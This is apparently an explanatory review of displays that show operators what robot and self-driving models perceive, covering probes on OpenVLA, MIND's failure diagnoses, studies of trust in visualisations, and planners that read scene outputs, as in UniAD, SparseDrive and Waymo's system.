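OpenAI Five's map lines showed decoded plans to spectators of a video game. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system closer to an operator's console. It connects OpenVLA, the robot-arm model also used in a later version of ProbeAct, to DIARC, a control program that reasons with explicit statements such as "bowl 1 is on plate 1".

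### A screen of decoded facts

OpenVLA's language model has 33 sets of activations, one from the input stage and one from each of its 32 layers. For each set, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict 224 facts about objects and another to predict 12 facts about the action. The object facts include whether one object is behind, on or inside another, and whether a drawer is open. The action facts cover which object the gripper holds and which object it should move towards. Each probe takes the set's 4,096 activations as input and predicts each fact separately.

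While the simulated robot works, the system reads the best layer for object facts and the best layer for action facts. The screen shows a camera picture on the left, refreshed at least five times a second, and the list of facts on the right. A fact turns green when it becomes true and red when it becomes false. After the task, the operator can drag a slider back to any earlier moment. Deep Space 1's operators had a similar combination of colours and stored history.

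Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers for both kinds of fact, but Lu and colleagues warn that the test was easy. They recorded only five successful episodes for each of ten tasks. In every task the robot puts a black bowl on a plate, and everything except the two bowls starts in the same place. They also dropped any fact that was true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, including whether the stove was on and whether objects were on the table. Yet the paper's example of an entry turning green is a bowl's "on the table" fact, a kind they dropped.

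The paper gives no score for always guessing the most common answer or for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much the probes read from OpenVLA's activations. Even at 95% accuracy, a screen showing 100 facts would, on average, have five wrong at any moment.

The recordings contain no failures, so they can't show what the display would look like when the arm misses the bowl. A program derived the labels for the "should move towards" facts from the simulation, so they identify the object the robot ought to approach. In a successful episode, the robot normally does approach that object. If the arm heads for the wrong bowl, the probe might still identify the right one, and the operator would get no warning.

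Lu and colleagues report no test with operators.

### Checking the facts against each other

DIARC receives the same facts as the screen. Because the probe predicts each fact separately, it can predict that a bowl is both on the plate and in the drawer. DIARC could detect this contradiction. The paper describes this check but does not test it.

The check would be weaker than Livingstone's, which compared the model's predictions with sensor readings. If two decoded facts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show whether the error is in the probe or in the robot's own estimate. The check would also miss mistakes that are consistent with each other. For example, if the bowl is in the drawer but the probe outputs "on the plate" and "not in the drawer", there is no contradiction to detect.

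Rules about changes over time would catch more. For example, a bowl should not move from the drawer to the plate unless the gripper has held it in between. Someone would have to write those rules by hand, as Livingstone's engineers did.

### From decoded facts to a written diagnosis

An operator watching a robot fail may prefer a short explanation to a long list of facts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a system that tries to write one. MIND trains a sparse autoencoder on a VLA's activations, then matches the resulting features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". It names a feature after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the name must also hold in episodes not used to choose it.

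During a task, MIND tracks how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. A weighted sum of these measurements gives a failure score s, which splits exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ w(j) · (z(j) − z̄(j))

Here z(j) is one measurement, z̄(j) is its average in successful runs, w(j) is its weight, and s̄ is the average score in successful runs. A language model then writes a note about the concepts that contributed most.

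If the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND reports an early decision if the "about to close" feature is active while the "near the bowl" feature is not. Some edits to the features support reading them this way. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature on moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction, so a feature's name can be correct for reading the robot's state and still mislead someone who uses the feature to steer.

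In simulation, MIND caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. MIND's alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began.

The diagnoses were much less reliable. The note gave the right kind of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, and in 3 of 8 cases on a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. In simulation, a mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well, so better-written notes would not help much. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the limit to their list of concepts, which covers too few stages of a task. On the real robot, features for holding the lid sometimes came on briefly when the robot had never grasped it, so an operator who believed the resulting note might look for a dropped lid.

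### Do people benefit from seeing a state estimate?

Most of the relevant experiments with people concern passengers in automated cars. The displays in these experiments show the output of a separate vision program or facts from a simulator, not facts decoded from the network driving the car. The experiments can therefore show whether seeing a state estimate helps people, but not whether a probe's output is good enough to help them.

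Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, showed 41 people two versions of a video of a ride through a busy city centre. In one version, a vision model had coloured the pixels it classified as vehicles, pedestrians or signs. The table gives the participants' average ratings.

| Rating | Plain video | Coloured video |
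|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 16.61 | 21.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mental load | 8.05 | 8.85 |
| Usability | 68.11 | 66.89 |

Only the difference in awareness was statistically significant. Participants rated their own awareness, so the result shows that they felt better informed, not that they noticed more hazards. They also rated the car's object recognition more highly with the colours, even though the colours flickered when the model was unsure. One participant, however, wrote that the display revealed "how bad the recognition still works".

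The choice of display also mattered. In an earlier test with 32 people and perfect colouring, marking all the objects on the windscreen raised awareness scores from 16.25 to 19.56. Showing the same information on a tablet raised them only to 16.94, and the tablet versions caused a higher mental load than the windscreen versions.

Predictions seem harder to display well than detected objects. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) found that people rated displays of predictions worse than displays of detected objects or of the car's planned path. People who disliked a display also thought less of the car. A poor display of a good estimate could therefore make an operator distrust a system that is working well.

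### Trust is a poor measure of a display

Many of these studies treat higher trust as a success, but an operator should trust a system only as far as it is reliable. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, showed driving videos to 50 people twice a day for three days. The videos had overlays generated by imperfect vision models, which could mark a cyclist as a pedestrian or wrongly predict that someone would cross. Trust and perceived safety rose over that time. The overlays gave people no reason to think the models were improving, so the rise more likely came from familiarity than from better judgement.

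*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used a program to adjust 16 properties of a display for an automated car, such as the size and transparency of its symbols, based on each person's ratings. Among 74 participants, ratings for trust, safety and mental load were similar in all conditions on the first day, including one with no display, but continuing the adjustments over three days improved them. This procedure finds the display people like best, which may not be the one that makes the car's mistakes easiest to see.

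People may prefer not to see the mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 passengers in a driving simulator spoken explanations of the car's actions. Some explanations were vague enough to hide the car's recognition errors, while others were specific and revealed them. Passengers felt more anxious and less safe when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. The researchers note that an operator who can take control may benefit from information that only worries a passenger.

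Results for displays of uncertainty also conflict, as Colley and colleagues (2026) recount. In one experiment, a simple symbol for uncertainty raised awareness and trust. In another, drivers who saw bars showing the car's reliability trusted it less but took control sooner. The second result could be better for an operator.

A display also takes effort to interpret. The 2022 study *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* compared explanations of what the car perceives, what this means and what will happen next. Explanations of what the situation means received the highest trust but came with a higher mental workload. Showing less may help. In two user studies aimed at remote operation, *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* found that colouring only selected kinds of object often worked as well as a realistic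 view, and sometimes better. These results are a reason not to put all 236 of Lu and colleagues' facts on one screen.

### Can people find the agent's mistakes?

The most relevant result for operators comes from agents that carry out tasks on a computer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tests an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If a decoded display had the same effect, operators would act sooner and more confidently but be wrong about as often.

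Other researchers have planted faults in agents and asked people to identify them, which is a good way to test a decoded display. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), the faulty agents combine an ordinary simulated driver with one that behaves differently, for example by trying to hit other cars. Thirteen participants investigated such agents by searching for particular kinds of behaviour or watching a fixed summary. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants had to say which of two game-playing agents had a malfunction. In preliminary trials, participants became overwhelmed when they could go back over individual examples and videos, so people using a slider like Lu and colleagues' may need guidance on where to look.

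Researchers could run a similar experiment using the test in which an object moves out of the robot's sight, and ask operators with and without the decoded display what the robot got wrong. The experiment should include cases in which the readout itself is wrong, since operators also need to notice those errors.

Displays for remote operators of cars are at an early stage too. Participants gave the display in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) good usability ratings, but they were clicking through a mock-up rather than supervising a vehicle.

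### Training the network to output its scene

The built-in readouts described earlier don't need a probe, and engineers can also make the network plan from the scene it outputs. UniAD is a well-known network with such outputs. Before it plans a path, it detects and tracks road users, maps the road, forecasts movements and predicts which space will be occupied.

Whether this restores what Livingstone's operators had depends on what the planner reads. Let s be the scene on the display and z the network's internal features. Three arrangements are possible:

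plan = g(s)

plan = g(z)

plan = g(s, z)

If the planner reads only s, a car missing from the display is also missing from the planner's input. The display then has fidelity by design, even when it is inaccurate, and an operator could change the plan by correcting it. If the planner reads only z, the display is a side product, like the built-in outputs described earlier. If it reads both, the display may explain some decisions but not others.

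*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compares UniAD's learned planner with 16 textbook planners in a simulator. The textbook planners received only UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road areas, the navigation command, and the car's own motion. In one scene, UniAD detected a car in its way, but its learned planner kept driving and hit the car after four seconds, scoring 1 out of 100. The best textbook planner treated the detected car as an obstacle and passed it on the left, scoring 99.

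An operator watching UniAD's display before the crash would have seen the other car correctly marked and had no reason to expect a collision. With the textbook planner, the operator could have understood the manoeuvre from the same display. Nine of the 16 textbook planners drove better overall than the learned one. Planning from the displayed scene therefore does not have to make driving worse, but this result comes from one network, whose learned planner may be unusually weak.

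### Ways around the display

A planner can use information missing from the displayed scene, even in a network that appears to plan from that scene. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that outputs a box for each road user, with its position, size, heading and speed, and lines for the road's edges and markings. The planner reads both the box and an associated list of internal features, which may contain information that the box does not show.

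The planner also receives a summary of the front camera's features that bypasses the list of objects. The designers included it partly so that obstacles the detector cannot find may still influence the plan. This is sensible for safety, but the car could swerve around something that never appears on the display.

One step does depend on the displayed forecasts. SparseDrive proposes several paths and gives a score of zero to any that would hit another road user if that user moved as predicted. An operator could see from the display why it rejected a path.

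In other networks the scene outputs are optional. *InsightDrive* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that PARA-Drive turns off some of its scene tasks while driving. If a car can drive with an output turned off, its plan does not depend on that output.

Stated facts can also be used to check a planner that does not read them. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tests a separate model that writes a fact sheet, including the gap to the vehicle ahead and the state of the traffic light. In one version, the planner is unchanged, and a check against these facts filters the paths it proposes. An operator could then see which fact excluded a path, but not why the planner proposed it.

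Engineers can test for a bypass by deleting one car from the scene output, leaving the internal features unchanged, and running the planner again. If the car should affect the plan but the plan stays the same, the planner is getting information about the car by another route.

### What a scene output costs

Training these outputs usually requires people or other software to label the objects in many recordings. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) train the network in *Driving on Registers* without 3D box labels, and it still matches or beats strong competitors on three driving benchmarks. It scores each proposed path for qualities such as safety and comfort. An operator could see that a path had a low safety score, but not which object made it unsafe.

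The extra outputs can also slow the network down. In Sun, Lin and colleagues' comparison, UniAD processed 1.8 frames per second and took 144 hours to train, while the smaller version of SparseDrive processed 9.0 frames per second and took 20 hours. Because both networks output a scene, much of UniAD's running and training time comes from its design.

More seriously, a planner restricted to the displayed scene loses whatever the display leaves out. UniAD's tracker detected 47% of the labelled objects in the test recordings, and the larger version of SparseDrive detected 60%. Many of the missed objects may have been distant or partly hidden, but a planner that used only these lists would have had no information about them. SparseDrive's camera bypass reduces this risk but leaves the explanation incomplete.

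### What Waymo says it does

Waymo describes a mixture of the two approaches. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the parts of Waymo's system exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers like the activations discussed here. The system also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, also lists objects and sensor embeddings together. If the planner uses both, engineers can inspect the list of objects, but that list does not account for every decision.

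Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model trained end to end controls Waymo's commercial fleet, much as one does at Tesla. The presence of explicit objects therefore does not mean that Waymo has kept the older, modular design.

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argues against systems that turn camera pixels directly into steering commands, because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai also told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo competes with the companies it criticises, so its assessment is not neutral.

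Waymo's main safeguard is a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a dangerous one. This system can prevent a collision without showing why the car proposed the path. To find the car's error, an engineer would still have to examine the explicit objects and, if those were correct, probe the embeddings.
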